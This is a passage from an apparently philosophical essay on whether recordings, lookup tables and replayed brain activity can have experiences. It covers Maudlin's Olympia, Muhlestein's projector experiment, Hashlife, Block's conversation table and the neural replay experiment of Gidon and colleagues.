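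Barnes's condition is also close to what Maudlin wanted to establish. Both think a mind needs actual causation as well as the right possibilities. Maudlin says the causal requirement goes beyond computation, because a machine table doesn't specify which physical events must produce which. Barnes makes causation part of computation, and so thinks a computational theory of consciousness could still be true. Which of them uses the word "computation" correctly doesn't matter much to the question of whether a recording has experiences.

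More seriously, the condition excludes Olympia but doesn't deal with the second row of the table. Klara without its unused taps still responds to the water, but it would go wrong on other numbers. If a functionalist adds Barnes's requirement to premise 3 without changing the rest of the premise, removing an unused tap could still end a toothache. The brain with a broken connection raises the same problem. To avoid it, the functionalist must also relax the demand for correct responses to inputs that never arrive.

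Under the condition, turning the pages of a plain flipbook clearly isn't computing, because page one may show the input to a computation but doesn't help cause page two. The hidden computers wouldn't change this as long as they stayed off.

### Multiplying by zero

Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replies that Maudlin has confused a program with the particular calculations that a machine performs. She imagines a machine that multiplies two numbers, where the water level in a tank represents a number and an empty tank represents zero. One of the two numbers happens to be zero every time, so the machine only ever knocks out stoppers and empties tanks. We could mistake it for a machine that always gives zero. To be running a multiplication program, it must also have machinery ready for pairs such as 3 and 5, even though that machinery never moves.

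She says Maudlin's reasoning would also rule out a computational theory of multiplication, which is absurd. She separates whether the machine is multiplying these two numbers, which depends on its current activity, from whether it is running a multiplication program, which also depends on what it would do with other numbers. Only the first needs to depend on current activity alone, so the extra machinery can matter to the second without contradiction.

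The comparison with multiplication isn't quite fair to Maudlin. We can easily say that a machine counts as multiplying because of what it would do with other numbers, since we have no strong reason to believe that multiplying depends only on what is happening at the moment. It is much harder to say that a toothache hurts because of what would happen in other circumstances, since whether it hurts seems to depend only on what is happening now.

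Hardcastle nevertheless applies her distinction to consciousness. She holds that having a particular experience depends on present activity, while being a *conscious system* also requires the ability to have other experiences in other circumstances. She accepts that the arm alone has the experience, even though it isn't a conscious system. In effect, she gives up premise 2 for single experiences but keeps it for whole systems.

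This is consistent, but it makes single experiences very easy to have. At one point she identifies having an experience with giving the appropriate output for an input, but for a brain she says that the right neurons must fire in the right order. A doll that cries when someone drops it meets the first standard but has nothing like neurons firing in it. As she points out, one input and output can also belong to many different programs, much as the blinker's run fits many rules. If those programs would go with different experiences, the actual output doesn't determine which experience occurred.

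She also questions Maudlin's claim that the arm is unresponsive, pointing out that it fills open troughs and drains those with a rod. But the arm responds to rods and covers that a builder arranged beforehand. If someone changes the water and leaves the rods and covers in place, the arm makes the same movements.

Hardcastle's reply is the most favorable to the idea that a flipbook has experiences. She imagines the wind blowing the leaves in her backyard into a pattern that briefly matches her brain state when she woke up. In her view, the leaves have the same experience for that moment, although they are not a conscious system. By the same reasoning, a page that matched her brain state would presumably have an experience whether or not anyone turned it, but the book would not be a conscious system because it couldn't respond to anything new. People who find this hard to believe have a reason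 to look for a stricter account of single experiences. The example also raises the problem of the rock again, because someone has to specify which features of the leaves must match which features of the brain.

### Dispositions in the parts that act

Klein's own response is to weaken premise 3. A *disposition* is a tendency that a thing has even when nothing triggers it. Salt, for example, is soluble even when it is dry. On a *dispositional theory of implementation*, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, which are the properties it has regardless of its surroundings. A system can then run a program on some inputs without having the machinery to run it on inputs that it never receives.

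Klara without the unused taps fits this description. The float still tends to rise in a full trough, and the gears still tend to open the drain when it does. Removing an unused tap doesn't alter these tendencies, because they belong to parts that act during the run. So we can say that Klara is calculating 3 + 1 even though it can no longer calculate 2 + 1. In the same way, an experience can depend on both present activity and computation. Bishop's first kind of deletion therefore need not affect the robot's experience, just as a break in an unused part of the brain need not affect a person's.

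The metal strips in Olympia's gears stop mattering too, because they don't touch any part that acts. But the arm's dispositions aren't much like Klara's. The arm tends to push a rod when it meets one, but it doesn't tend to respond to a full trough by draining it. If running Klara's program requires parts that respond to the tape, the arm isn't running it, and attaching idle copies doesn't change that.

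Klein later allowed that Olympia computes something. He compared machines that merely reproduce a series of changes to Alan Turing's *O-machines*, which can consult an "oracle" that gives them an answer in a single step. Klein defines a machine's basic operations by where one can intervene in it. If a tester jams the gear that opens the drain while Klara is adding one to 3, the answer changes. If the tester jams the same gear in every copy of Klara inside Olympia, Olympia still gives 4. The two machines respond alike to changes in their input, but not to changes in how they work. On this view, Olympia doesn't threaten theories that require a mind to work as an ordinary Turing machine does.

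A printed page also has dispositions, such as to bend under a thumb and to absorb light where there is ink. But it has no tendency to turn a live row into a live column, and turning it over doesn't change the pattern on the next page. So the dispositional theory doesn't count a plain flipbook as a computation, even though it requires much less than Chalmers did.

In 2012, the philosopher Gary Bartlett argued that Klein's proposal doesn't save computational theories of experience. He thinks it very plausible that nothing computes unless it is sensitive to its input, since otherwise rocks and pails of water could count as computing. Functionalists therefore face a dilemma, because a strict sensitivity requirement makes experience depend on parts that do nothing, while a loose one implies that objects nobody considers conscious have experiences.

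If a system has to behave correctly on only one input, Chalmers's clock counts as running the blinker once its successive states are labelled "row" and "column" in turn, so this requirement is too loose. The clock's dispositions really do produce its changes. A flipbook doesn't meet even this standard, because its pages don't produce one another, but a motor that turned the pages might.

Percy (2024) finds a similar problem in a wider range of computational accounts. Each one he examines has trouble maintaining at once that computation makes a causal difference, that the material doesn't matter, and that consciousness is not almost everywhere. He doesn't think that principle alone can settle the debate, and suggests that some complex algorithms might avoid the problem, though none that anyone has specified so far.

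A requirement between the two extremes is that each part that acts during a run responds to the others. The neurons that fire in a brain with an unused broken connection meet it, because each fires in response to the neurons that signal to it. The clock fails, because it has no nine parts that affect one another as the cells do. Olympia's arm also fails, because the rods, not the water, determine what it does. The requirement still depends on some facts about what would have happened, such as that a neuron would have stayed silent without its neighbours' signals, but only on facts about parts that were active at the time. Even so, an idle back-up could make such a fact false without changing the activity, as Billy's rock did for Suzy's. To avoid this, the requirement would have to be that the neighbours' signals actually made the neuron fire, whatever would have happened without them.

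## A grid that is partly computed and partly played back

Olympia separates the machine that responds to new inputs from the arm that goes through the recorded run. In a cellular automaton, an experimenter can mix computing and playback more finely by letting some cells follow the rules while a film sets the states of the others. In *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, Muhlestein (2013) designs such a grid and uses it to argue against computational functionalism. Marchal's film of Alice's dream was an important inspiration for the design.

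### Woody and the projector

The experiment starts with a computer that emulates the brain, body and surroundings of a volunteer called Woody. The computer takes its random numbers from a table prepared beforehand, so the same starting state and inputs always produce the same run. The experimenters save the starting state, ask Woody whether he is conscious and whether he smells anything, and feed in the signals for the scent of roses. He answers that he is conscious and smells a lovely rose. The experimenters can restore the saved state and repeat the run as often as they like.

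They then move the emulation to an enormous array that runs the Game of Life. Each cell has a light, detectors for its eight neighbours' lights, and a logic unit that applies Conway's rules and switches the cell's own light on or off. A clock sets when the cells read their detectors.

The experimenters film the lights during one run. Then they reset the array, run it again with the same inputs, and project the film onto it so that every bright spot lands on a cell that is already lit. Some of the projected light scatters into the detectors of neighbouring cells. The detectors give the same readings as before, so the logic units do the same work and Woody gives the same answer. But a cell under a bright spot can no longer signal "off", because its neighbours would detect the film's light even if its own light went out. Muhlestein calls the ability to respond correctly to any valid input *counterfactual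 sensitivity*, and says the array loses it when the projector comes on.

If consciousness requires that ability, Woody loses consciousness at the same moment, although every cell behaves as before. Suppose the experimenters add a device that checks the inputs and turns off the projector if they differ from the original ones. The array can now respond correctly to any input, so Woody should be conscious again, even though the device does not affect the cells during the run. The experimenters could instead just promise to turn off the projector before they change the inputs. Muhlestein remarks that Woody would then be conscious to the degree that they keep their promises.

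A functionalist could drop the requirement, but Muhlestein thinks that would mean granting consciousness to Olympia's arm and Putnam's rock. Muhlestein therefore rejects computational functionalism, but admits a drawback. We might one day build a Woody that passed every imaginable test for consciousness without being conscious, and we would be strongly tempted to give it full rights.

### What the projector takes away

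A projector can add light but can't remove it, so the film can hide the erasure of a cell but not the addition of one. Suppose the array is showing the blinker's live row and the film shows the same row. If a tester switches off the centre cell, its neighbours still detect light there, and the cells above and below it come alive as usual. But if the tester lights the cell above the centre, its neighbours detect it, and the next state has seven live cells instead of three. The array has lost only part of its ability to respond to changes, so Muhlestein goes too far in describing the projected Woody as having none.

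The film also doesn't replace the cells' work. In one version of the design, each cell's light is four times as bright as a detector needs when the projector is off. When the projector is on, the cell and the film each supply twice what the detector needs, so the total stays the same and either would be enough on its own. This resembles the story of Suzy and Billy, except that both rocks hit the bottle together. Muhlestein argues that nobody can say which photons "really" signalled the cell's state, because photons of the same wavelength are identical.

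A functionalist doesn't need to say which. Half of the light still comes from a cell that lit up because of what its neighbours were doing, so the cells are still acting on one another and the film only adds to their signals. In Olympia's arm, the rods have replaced this interaction, and the rock's states were never connected in the right way. A functionalist who requires the parts to act on one another can therefore say that Woody stays conscious under the projector without saying the same of the arm or the rock. This requires an account of causation that handles two sufficient causes at once, and philosophers disagree about how to give one.

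The paper ends with a list of harder variations. The experimenters might project onto only a few cells, disconnect the lights of some cells, or switch some cells off completely and let the film send their signals. In the last case, the film does replace the cells. Muhlestein doesn't work through these variations, but the three-by-three blinker is small enough that we can.

### One cell at a time

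Suppose each cell in the blinker's nine-cell grid either follows Conway's rules or plays back its states from an earlier run. The present frame shows the live row, and the next shows the live column. A tester changes one of the nine cells in the present frame and checks which cells change in the next. When all nine cells follow the rules, every such change affects the next frame, and most affect three cells. Counting each pair of a changed cell and a cell it affects as one link gives 29 links.

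The table switches the cells to playback in reading order, one after another:

| Cell switched to playback | Single changes to the row that still alter the next frame | Links left |
|---|---|---|
| none | all nine | 29 |
| top left | all nine | 27 |
| top centre | all nine | 22 |
| top right | all nine | 20 |
| middle left | all except top left | 16 |
| centre | all except top left | 13 |
| middle right | the six in the middle and bottom rows | 9 |
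| bottom left | the six in the middle and bottom rows | 7 |
| bottom centre | bottom centre and bottom right | 2 |
| bottom right | none | 0 |

The grid shows the same blinker at every stage if the tester leaves it alone. The table covers only single changes, and some cells matter in combination after they have stopped mattering alone. After the fourth switch, for example, lighting the top left cell has no effect by itself, but if the tester has also lit the top centre cell, the centre cell has four live neighbours instead of three and dies. Even when only the bottom right cell still follows the rules, 160 of the 511 possible alterations to the row would change the next frame.

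So dependence does decrease gradually, but the number of cells on playback doesn't tell us how much is left, or of what kind. Suppose we start again and switch only the middle column to playback. Sixteen links remain, as many as after four switches in the table. Yet the tester can now erase any or all of the live row without affecting the next frame, as with a flipbook. The step from the live column back to the row still depends on the current frame. The cells to the left and right of the centre still follow the rules, and they come alive because they count three live neighbours. If the tester erases the centre of the column, they stay dead.

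In another of Muhlestein's variations, the experimenters switch off every cell that was never lit during the run. In the blinker these are the four corners. St Jules (2022), in *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity*, objects to theories on which a neuron that never fires could affect what somebody experiences, calling the idea "unphysical". But the blinker's dark corners are active during the run. Each one counts two live neighbours and stays dead for that reason. Its darkness also affects other cells, since a live top corner would give the top centre cell a fourth live neighbour and prevent its birth. Switching off a corner therefore removes a process that was going on during the run, unlike removing one of Klara's unused taps.

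One cell makes almost no difference in an array the size of Woody's, so his experience seems more likely to fade gradually, as dependence does, than to stop at a particular switch. But a theory of fading would have to specify what experience depends on. It might be the share of cells that follow the rules, the number of links, or whether influence can travel from one group of cells to another and back. In the blinker, switching the middle column to playback leaves two-thirds of the cells following the rules but breaks the return path from the row. We can't settle the matter by asking Woody, because the film supplies more and more of his answer, and he would praise the rose at every stage.

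### Films that calculate their frames

Most digital films mix storing and computing in a different way. Successive frames are usually so alike that storing each one in full would waste space. A *codec*, the method that compresses and decompresses the film, predicts a frame from an earlier one and stores only the difference, or *residual*. *Video compression and motion compensation* explains that a good prediction leaves a small residual, which needs few bits. To show the film, the decoder makes the same prediction from frames it has already decoded and adds the residual, as *What is H.264?* describes for one common standard.

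The simplest prediction is that nothing will change. For the blinker, the residual is then an instruction to flip the four cells directly above, below, left and right of the centre. The same flips turn the row into the column and back again, so the file needs only the first frame and this instruction, repeated. If a tester erases the centre cell of the first frame in the decoder's memory, the next frame is a column with a gap in the middle, and the gap remains in every later frame.

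The frames of this film depend on one another, unlike the pages of the printed flipbook. In one respect their dependence is stricter than that between states on the board, because each of the 512 possible frames leads to a different next frame, whereas Conway's rules turn both the gapped row and the empty grid into an empty grid. But the film follows the codec's rule instead of Conway's rules, which would have emptied the grid after the cell was erased.

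Real codecs also allow for movement by shifting parts of earlier frames to predict a new one, as Vcodex's *H.264/AVC Inter Prediction* describes. They also include some frames that don't rely on any others. These limit how far errors spread, according to *Advanced Video Compression Techniques*. An erased cell would therefore reappear at the next such frame. Artists who make "datamoshing" videos disable these frames so that the movements of one scene smear the colours of another.

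A compressed film of Woody's array would therefore have frames that are causally connected, but not in the way his brain requires. A deleted neuron might stay missing from later frames, but the other neurons would still fire on schedule, as in ordinary playback, because the residuals would make the decoder show them firing.

A codec could also predict each frame using Conway's rules. The residuals would then all be blank, the file would contain only the first frame, and playing the film would mean running the Game of Life. But a codec that used the quarter-turn rule would also leave blank residuals for the blinker, so a small file doesn't show that the decoder is following Conway's rules.

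### Reusing what has been worked out

Hashlife, an algorithm that the programmer Bill Gosper devised for running the Game of Life, follows Conway's rules, although it looks up most of its results. As Gosper (1984) describes in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces*, it divides the grid into square blocks. The contents of a block 2^*n* cells wide determine the state of its central part, half as wide, 2^(*n*−2) steps later. For a four-by-four block, Hashlife works out the central two-by-two block one step later by counting neighbours. For larger blocks, it combines the results of smaller ones. It stores every result and looks it up when the same block appears again.

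There are only 2^16 = 65,536 different four-by-four blocks, so the program never needs to count neighbours for more than that many, however long it runs. In repetitive patterns, reusing stored results avoids a huge amount of computation. Rokicki (2006), in *An Algorithm for Compressing Space and Time*, reports running a pattern called the breeder for a trillion steps in less than a second, by which time the pattern had more than 10²¹ live cells.

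Suppose Hashlife has already stored the result for a four-by-four block that contains the blinker's row. If a tester erases the row's centre cell, the program has a different block and needs a different result. It either looks up the result for the gapped row or computes it by counting neighbours, and either way the centre is empty one step later, as it should be. This works because Hashlife stores each result with the block that leads to it, whereas a flipbook stores its frames by page number. Later states can therefore depend on earlier ones in the right way even when the program uses stored results.

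Hashlife can advance a larger block, 256 cells wide, by 64 steps at once, and if the result is already in memory, it needn't produce any of the states in between. Suppose Woody's array ran on Hashlife, with the inputs built into the starting pattern. The experimenters restore the saved state and ask about the rose again. Hashlife finds the whole pattern in memory and can return his answer immediately. Muhlestein holds that identical runs must give Woody identical experiences, but this second run contains almost nothing besides the question and the answer. If his experience depends on the steps in between, he may have smelled the rose only once. The stored result may even come from a later moment in his life, since Gosper notes that an "old" block may belong to a later simulated time than the "new" one that reuses it.

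A machine can use a lookup table without skipping any steps. For example, we could write Conway's rules as a table with 18 entries, covering a live or dead cell with anything from zero to eight live neighbours. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Mathematical Model of GLUTs and Lookups*, Lee Corbin (2008) considers a table that instead uses the state of the entire Life board to look up the next state. For the small grid, this table has 512 entries. It produces every frame in order, and every alteration has the right effect, but the machine never counts a cell's neighbours. Corbin held that such a table would not be conscious, although it looks like ordinary computation from the outside. But if the machine stores the nine cells separately, it seems to satisfy all of Chalmers's 832 conditionals. To agree with Corbin, a functionalist would need a further requirement about how the machine gets from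 one state to the next.

### A reply for every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the American philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that looks up everything it says. He is responding to the *Turing Test*, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Programmers list all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

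The machine has a sensible answer to anything the judge might type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. A flipbook of Aunt Bertha's brain would show every step behind one set of answers but couldn't answer a new question, whereas Block's machine can answer any question without going through those steps. A tester would discover this by interfering with the inside of the machine, but not by only asking questions. Making Aunt Bertha forget her sister's name would affect her answers in many conversations, while changing one of the machine's stored conversations would affect only that one.

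Block accepts that the machine may be impossible to build. On one rough estimate it would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He only needs it to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers. Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends the Turing Test against this argument by arguing that no memorizing machine could pass it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the definition that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion in the number of possible conversations. Block replied that this is already a condition on how the system works inside, and his point was that intelligence depends on such conditions. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process,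 shows that it lacks intelligence.

Julian (2026) argues in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* that a true table of this kind would be too large for even a civilization with a galaxy's resources to build, and that anything it could build instead would be conscious. This has some merit, because a builder would have to compress the table, and the codec that used Conway's rules shows that compression can replace lookup with computation. But Block expected programmers to find many ways of saving memory that didn't make the machine more intelligent, and a quarter-turn codec saves as much space on the blinker as one that follows the rules.

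Block's argument is about intelligence and does not by itself show that the machine has no experiences. *Re: Implementation* (1999), another mailing-list post, reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec thought the table no less conscious than any other program that passed the test.

### Where did the table come from?

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, imagines a body controlled by a giant lookup table instead of a brain. The body talks about its inner life and writes philosophy papers about consciousness. Yudkowsky argues that we must ask what produced the table, because a table that does this is far too improbable to take for granted. The obvious answer is that somebody computed it from a description of a human brain. The talk about consciousness then comes from a conscious process. Yudkowsky compares the table to a mobile phone, where the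 words about consciousness come from the person at the other end.

Suppose instead that somebody generated vast numbers of random tables and picked one that behaved like a person. Yudkowsky replies that whatever did the picking must have known what a person would say, and was probably conscious itself. He adds that if a philosopher stipulates that the right table came out by luck, the specification came from the philosopher's own mind.

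The phone comparison is inexact, and Block had already contrasted his machine with a two-way radio. Someone at the other end of a radio hears the question and thinks of an answer, but no signal from the judge reaches the programmers, who finished their work before the conversation began. In that respect the table is more like a recording than a phone, although it contains every conversation rather than just one.

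Yudkowsky's question also concerns the table's causal history, which may explain why the table gives the answers it does without showing that anyone has an experience when it gives them. He accepts that the table itself isn't conscious. He writes that a working table pulled out of the bin by pure chance wouldn't be conscious either, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. Block likewise says that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, since it would process information in the same elementary way. The computed table would differ from the chance one in its history, because computing it, Yudkowsky notes, would have meant creating an unimaginable number of human beings, some of them in extreme pain, before anybody asked it a question.

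## Recorded brain activity played back into the same neurons

Someone who thinks experience needs a living brain can dismiss Block's machine and the flipbook without asking how their states are connected, because neither contains neurons. That objection doesn't apply if we record the activity of a living brain and play it back into the same neurons. The material is the same and every neuron fires with the same timing as before, so if anything important is missing, it probably has to do with what makes the neurons fire.

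### Zuboff's scattered brain

The scattered brain that Maudlin contrasted with Olympia comes from Zuboff's 1981 short story *The Story of a Brain*. A rich young man's body is rotting away, except for his nervous system. His scientist friends move his brain to a bath of nutrients and use electrodes to produce the patterns of firing that go with pleasant experiences, such as looking down through a hole in a frozen pond. They all accept a "neural theory of experience", the view that the pattern of activity in a brain determines what its owner experiences. They disagree about whether the activity causes the experience or is the experience, but both sides expect the project to work.

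A drunken watchman stumbles into the bath and splits the brain in two, so impulses can no longer cross between the halves. The friends don't want to wait two months for it to heal, so one of them, Bert, proposes joining the halves with tiny wires. A colleague, Cassander, worries that the halves may have to be close together to share an experience. The others ask how the halves could detect that wires connected them. They reject the wires only because impulses would take slightly longer to cross, which would spoil the timing, and radio signals would have the same fault.

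Bert then suggests fitting each half with a cartridge that plays a stored program of the impulses the other half would have sent. This removes the delay, because impulses no longer have to travel between the halves. Cassander objects that this gives up the causal connection between the halves as well as their closeness. His colleagues again reply that it makes no difference to a neuron where its impulses come from.

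That reply treats the wires and the cartridges alike, but they differ when a tester silences a neuron in the left half. The neuron's wire then carries no impulse, so the neuron at the other end may stay silent too, whereas a cartridge delivers the impulse anyway. Marchal overlooked the same difference in his remark about prescience.

Once the friends stop requiring causal connection, they soon stop requiring that both halves run on the same day or face each other. Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath, and billions of people across the galaxy tend one each. They still make the neurons fire in the right order, but they have never asked why the order should matter if so little else does.

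Two of these people, both called Spoilar, work out what the theory implies. The first replaces a worn neuron with a fresh one of the same type and realizes that one neuron could fire in place of all the others like it. A single firing by one neuron of each type would then be enough for every possible experience. The second notices that the people around him have brains too, with perhaps millions of neurons of each type firing at any moment, so every pattern the project could schedule already occurs somewhere among their neurons. If such a pattern is enough for an experience, his own life might consist of unconnected firings in other people's heads, and he would have no reason to trust what he had learned about brains, including the neural theory itself.

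The story suggests that some condition like Cassander's must hold, but leaves open which one. Requiring the firings to be close together isn't enough, because the second Spoilar can find all the firings he needs inside a single head. Requiring a causal connection works better, because the firings he picks out don't cause one another in the order his pattern requires. As with the dust in Egan's novel, they form the pattern only because he has selected them.

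### The green light

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) reworks Zuboff's story with techniques that neuroscientists already use on a small scale. Nobody has carried out the experiment it describes or knows whether it will ever be possible.

Recording and replaying the activity of a single neuron is routine. An amplifier called a *voltage clamp* measures the voltage across a cell's membrane and injects whatever current will hold it at a chosen value. That value can change from moment to moment, so the clamp can make a neuron repeat an *action potential*, the brief electrical pulse it produces when it fires. Physiologists have done this at the squid's giant synapse, where one large nerve cell signals to another. When they replayed a pulse recorded in the first cell, the second cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original. A human brain, however,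 has about 86 billion neurons. The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues could cite had 65,536 recording channels, or one for every 1.3 million neurons.

In the thought experiment, a participant watches a screen and presses a button when she consciously sees a green light, while experimenters record every action potential in her brain. Gidon and colleagues start from the hypothesis that these firings cause her experience, and after each of three steps they ask the reader whether to keep that hypothesis. Zenon Pylyshyn had earlier imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with microchips that did the same job, so each part still affected the others. Gidon and colleagues instead keep the neurons but remove their effects on one another.

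In step 1, a voltage clamp on the cell body of every neuron plays back the recording. Suppose that during the recording, neuron *a* fired and its signal made neuron *b* fire a moment later. During the replay, both fire with the same timing, but the clamps cause both firings. The signal from *a* still reaches *b*, where the clamp cancels any effect it would have had on the voltage. If *a* had been kept silent during the recording, *b* would not have fired, but during the replay *b* fires at the recorded time whatever *a* does.

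The replay also drives the neurons that move her hand, so the participant presses the button again whether or not she sees green. If she doesn't see it, something besides the firing must explain why she had the experience only the first time, since the same neurons fired in the same way both times. If she does see it, the neurons don't need to make one another fire for her to have the experience.

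In step 2, the experimenters use light to block the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The light shuts the receptors on the receiving side, which the experimenters have already replaced with light-sensitive versions. Neuron *a* still fires and releases its chemical signal, but the signal no longer opens any channels in *b*. The clamps keep all the neurons firing as before, and the participant still presses the button, because the light doesn't block the connections to her spinal cord. Someone who said yes to step 1 but says no now must explain how the synapses contributed to the participant's experience when they made no difference to the firing. They might point to the chemistry of the synapses, which were still responding in step 1. Someone who still says yes accepts that a brain can be conscious when all its neurons are disconnected from one another.

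In step 3, surgeons cut the visual cortex away from the rest of the brain, and the clamps play the recording back into both parts. Surgeons already remove healthy temporal cortex to reach the source of some epileptic seizures, and many of its neurons can survive for a couple of days. If the participant saw green in step 2 but doesn't after the cut, then the cut made a difference that blocking every synapse did not. If she sees green while the severed cortex is still in place but not after the surgeons lift it out, then distance matters, and we should ask whether the size of a brain affects its owner's consciousness. If she sees green throughout, further cuts shouldn't matter either, even if her neurons end up scattered across the world. Gidon and colleagues later described a conscious scattered brain as the absurd conclusion of their argument.

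Zuboff's scientists considered separating the halves of the brain before they gave up the causal connection between them. Here the causal connection is removed first, while the brain is still intact. If consciousness requires that connection, the participant loses consciousness in step 1, although nothing about her looks different.

Gidon and colleagues also note that brains replay their own earlier activity, apparently to strengthen memories. But in natural replay, the neurons still trigger one another. Gidon and colleagues add that the participant's brain isn't cut off from the world, because the green light shaped the recording and the recording moves her hand. The recording does connect her brain to the original light, but none of her neurons would respond to a fire alarm that went off during the replay.

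### Where people change their answer

The neuroscientist Anna Schapiro described a similar experiment on Twitter, in which a machine records your neurons for 30 seconds while you wave at yourself in a mirror, then plays the activity back into them. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain* gives the results of her poll. Seventy per cent of respondents thought that you would see yourself waving during the replay. This fell to 28 per cent once the synapses were blocked, 24 per cent if laboratories around the world each fired some of the neurons, and 11 per cent if a mix-up over time zones also put the firings in the wrong order.

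The Twitter poll shows where people's intuitions change, though it isn't evidence about consciousness. The largest fall comes when the synapses stop working, even though the replay has already stopped the neurons from making one another fire. Respondents may have thought that synaptic chemistry matters in itself. They may also have found a blocked connection easier to notice than one that a machine is overriding.

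The blog's author also thinks the replay stops being conscious once the synapses are blocked. On this view, being conscious of something includes recognizing it and remembering it afterwards. Blocked synapses can't store a memory, so you would later feel that you had blacked out. The author thinks that with working synapses, you might remember during the replay that you had already done this once. But an exact replay rules that out, because noticing the repetition would require some neurons to fire differently than they did the first time.

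A new memory could still form, since synapses can change in strength when the neurons on both sides fire. After the experimenters removed the clamps, the participant might recall two green lights. But as a commenter on the post suggests, the replay might only have implanted a false memory. The lack of a memory wouldn't prove much either, since people forget most of their dreams.

SelfAwarePatterns also points out that no test could show whether anyone was conscious during the replay with blocked synapses, because the behaviour and the brain scans would both come from the recording. Gidon and colleagues call the replay a decisive way to find out whether experience depends on neuronal activity or on cause and effect between neurons, but it is hard to see what the experimenters would measure. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) proposes that artificial activation can produce any conscious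 state, and notes that the subject couldn't discover by experiment what was driving the neurons. As with the mind replayed from a disk, the subject's inability to discover this doesn't show that the subject is conscious.

Larkum said on the podcast Brain Inspired that he was agnostic and very conflicted, but would probably answer no at step 1. He suggested that we perceive by comparing what the senses deliver with what the brain expected, and that experience lies in the difference. If everything is a repeat, nothing can differ from what the brain expects. However, the recording might include a surprise, and the replay would then reproduce the firing that went with it. It wouldn't reproduce the comparison, because the expected and actual signals no longer affect the neurons that compared them. His suggestion therefore also seems to require neurons to act on one another.

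### What theories of consciousness imply

Gidon and colleagues use the three steps to examine existing theories. For each one, they ask when the participant would stop seeing green:

| Theory | What consciousness depends on | When it ends, according to Gidon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's theory | firing of particular neurons | never |
| Recurrent processing | feedback between areas of the cortex | never |
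| Zeki's micro-consciousness | activity in separate brain regions | never |
| Global workspace | broadcasting information across the brain | nothing in the theory requires it to end |
| Higher-order thought | processing that represents one's own mental states | nothing in the theory requires it to end |
| Dendritic integration | top-down signals arriving at the upper branches of certain neurons | undecided |
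| Biological naturalism | the right causal powers of living tissue | undecided |
| Electromagnetic-field theories | the brain's electromagnetic field | step 3 |
| Integrated information | possible causes and effects within the network | step 1 |

Defenders of several theories could dispute how Gidon and colleagues classify those theories. Gidon and colleagues reason that feedback, in the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, serves to make certain neurons fire, so a clamp that makes those neurons fire can replace it. But they also describe feedback as the influence of some neurons on others, which the clamps override. Lamme could say that the firing in the visual cortex during the replay isn't feedback, because no signal from a higher area produced it.

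Defenders of global workspace theory face a similar choice. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it so widely that the systems for memory, speech and planning can all use it. The replay reproduces the firing that a broadcast causes. But a clamped memory system isn't using any information, because it would fire the same way whatever the visual cortex sent.

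Functionalists have an independent reason to require cause and effect between neurons, although Gidon and colleagues wonder whether the requirement would be an ad hoc way to avoid conscious scattered brains. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) defines functionalism in general as the view that a mental state's causal relations make it the state it is. The clamps change those relations in step 1. In their 2025 paper on the simulated replay, Gidon and colleagues write that, for a functionalist, changing a system's functional organization means changing its consciousness. That is hard to reconcile with their earlier view that workspace theory has no inherent reason to deny that a scattered brain is conscious.

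A more formal version of functionalism gives the same result. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) considers a system with two parts, *x* and *y*, each either on or off. At every step, *x* takes the value *y* just had, and *y* takes the value *x* just had, or the opposite value if an input arrives. If *x* starts on, *y* starts off and no input arrives, the two parts take turns being on. If a tester also turns *y* on at the start, both stay on. But if clamps drive the parts through a recording of the original run, *x* still switches off on schedule even when the tester turns *y* on. The paper excludes a film of a brain because changing one of its states has no systematic effect on later ones. The paper's account also requires that a system would respond correctly to changes even if nobody makes them, so it is open to Maudlin's objection.

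Higher-order theories have less clear implications for the replay. They hold that a person sees green consciously only if a further mental state represents the seeing. Some defenders allow that further state to occur without the perception it represents, so they may not require the perception to cause it. They would still have to decide whether firing produced by a clamp represents anything. SelfAwarePatterns expects defenders of workspace, higher-order and recurrent theories to say that their theories were never meant to cover the replay. In that case, the theories would leave open whether the participant stays conscious.

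Field theories give a reason to deny that the participant is still conscious when the surgeons remove the cortex, because moving neurons apart changes the field. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that Johnjoe McFadden thinks an electromagnetic field can bind colours, objects and places into one experience because the field is itself a single thing. But the earlier steps might also disturb the field. The clamps in step 1 inject currents, and step 2 stops the currents at synapses, which produce much of the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. Gidon and colleagues say that the participant stays conscious in these steps only if the steps leave the relevant part of the field unchanged, which a field theorist could doubt.

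Searle, whose view is listed in the table as biological naturalism, attributes consciousness to the brain's causal powers without specifying which ones. If the important power is sending pulses along nerve fibres, the participant stays conscious in step 1, because the replayed pulses travel too. Dendritic integration theory, which Aru and Larkum helped develop, leaves a similar gap. A clamp on the cell body bypasses the upper branches, which are crucial in the theory. The theory doesn't specify whether those branches matter in themselves or only because they help determine when the cell fires, so its own proponents can't tell what it implies about the replay.

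### A heart that beats to a recording

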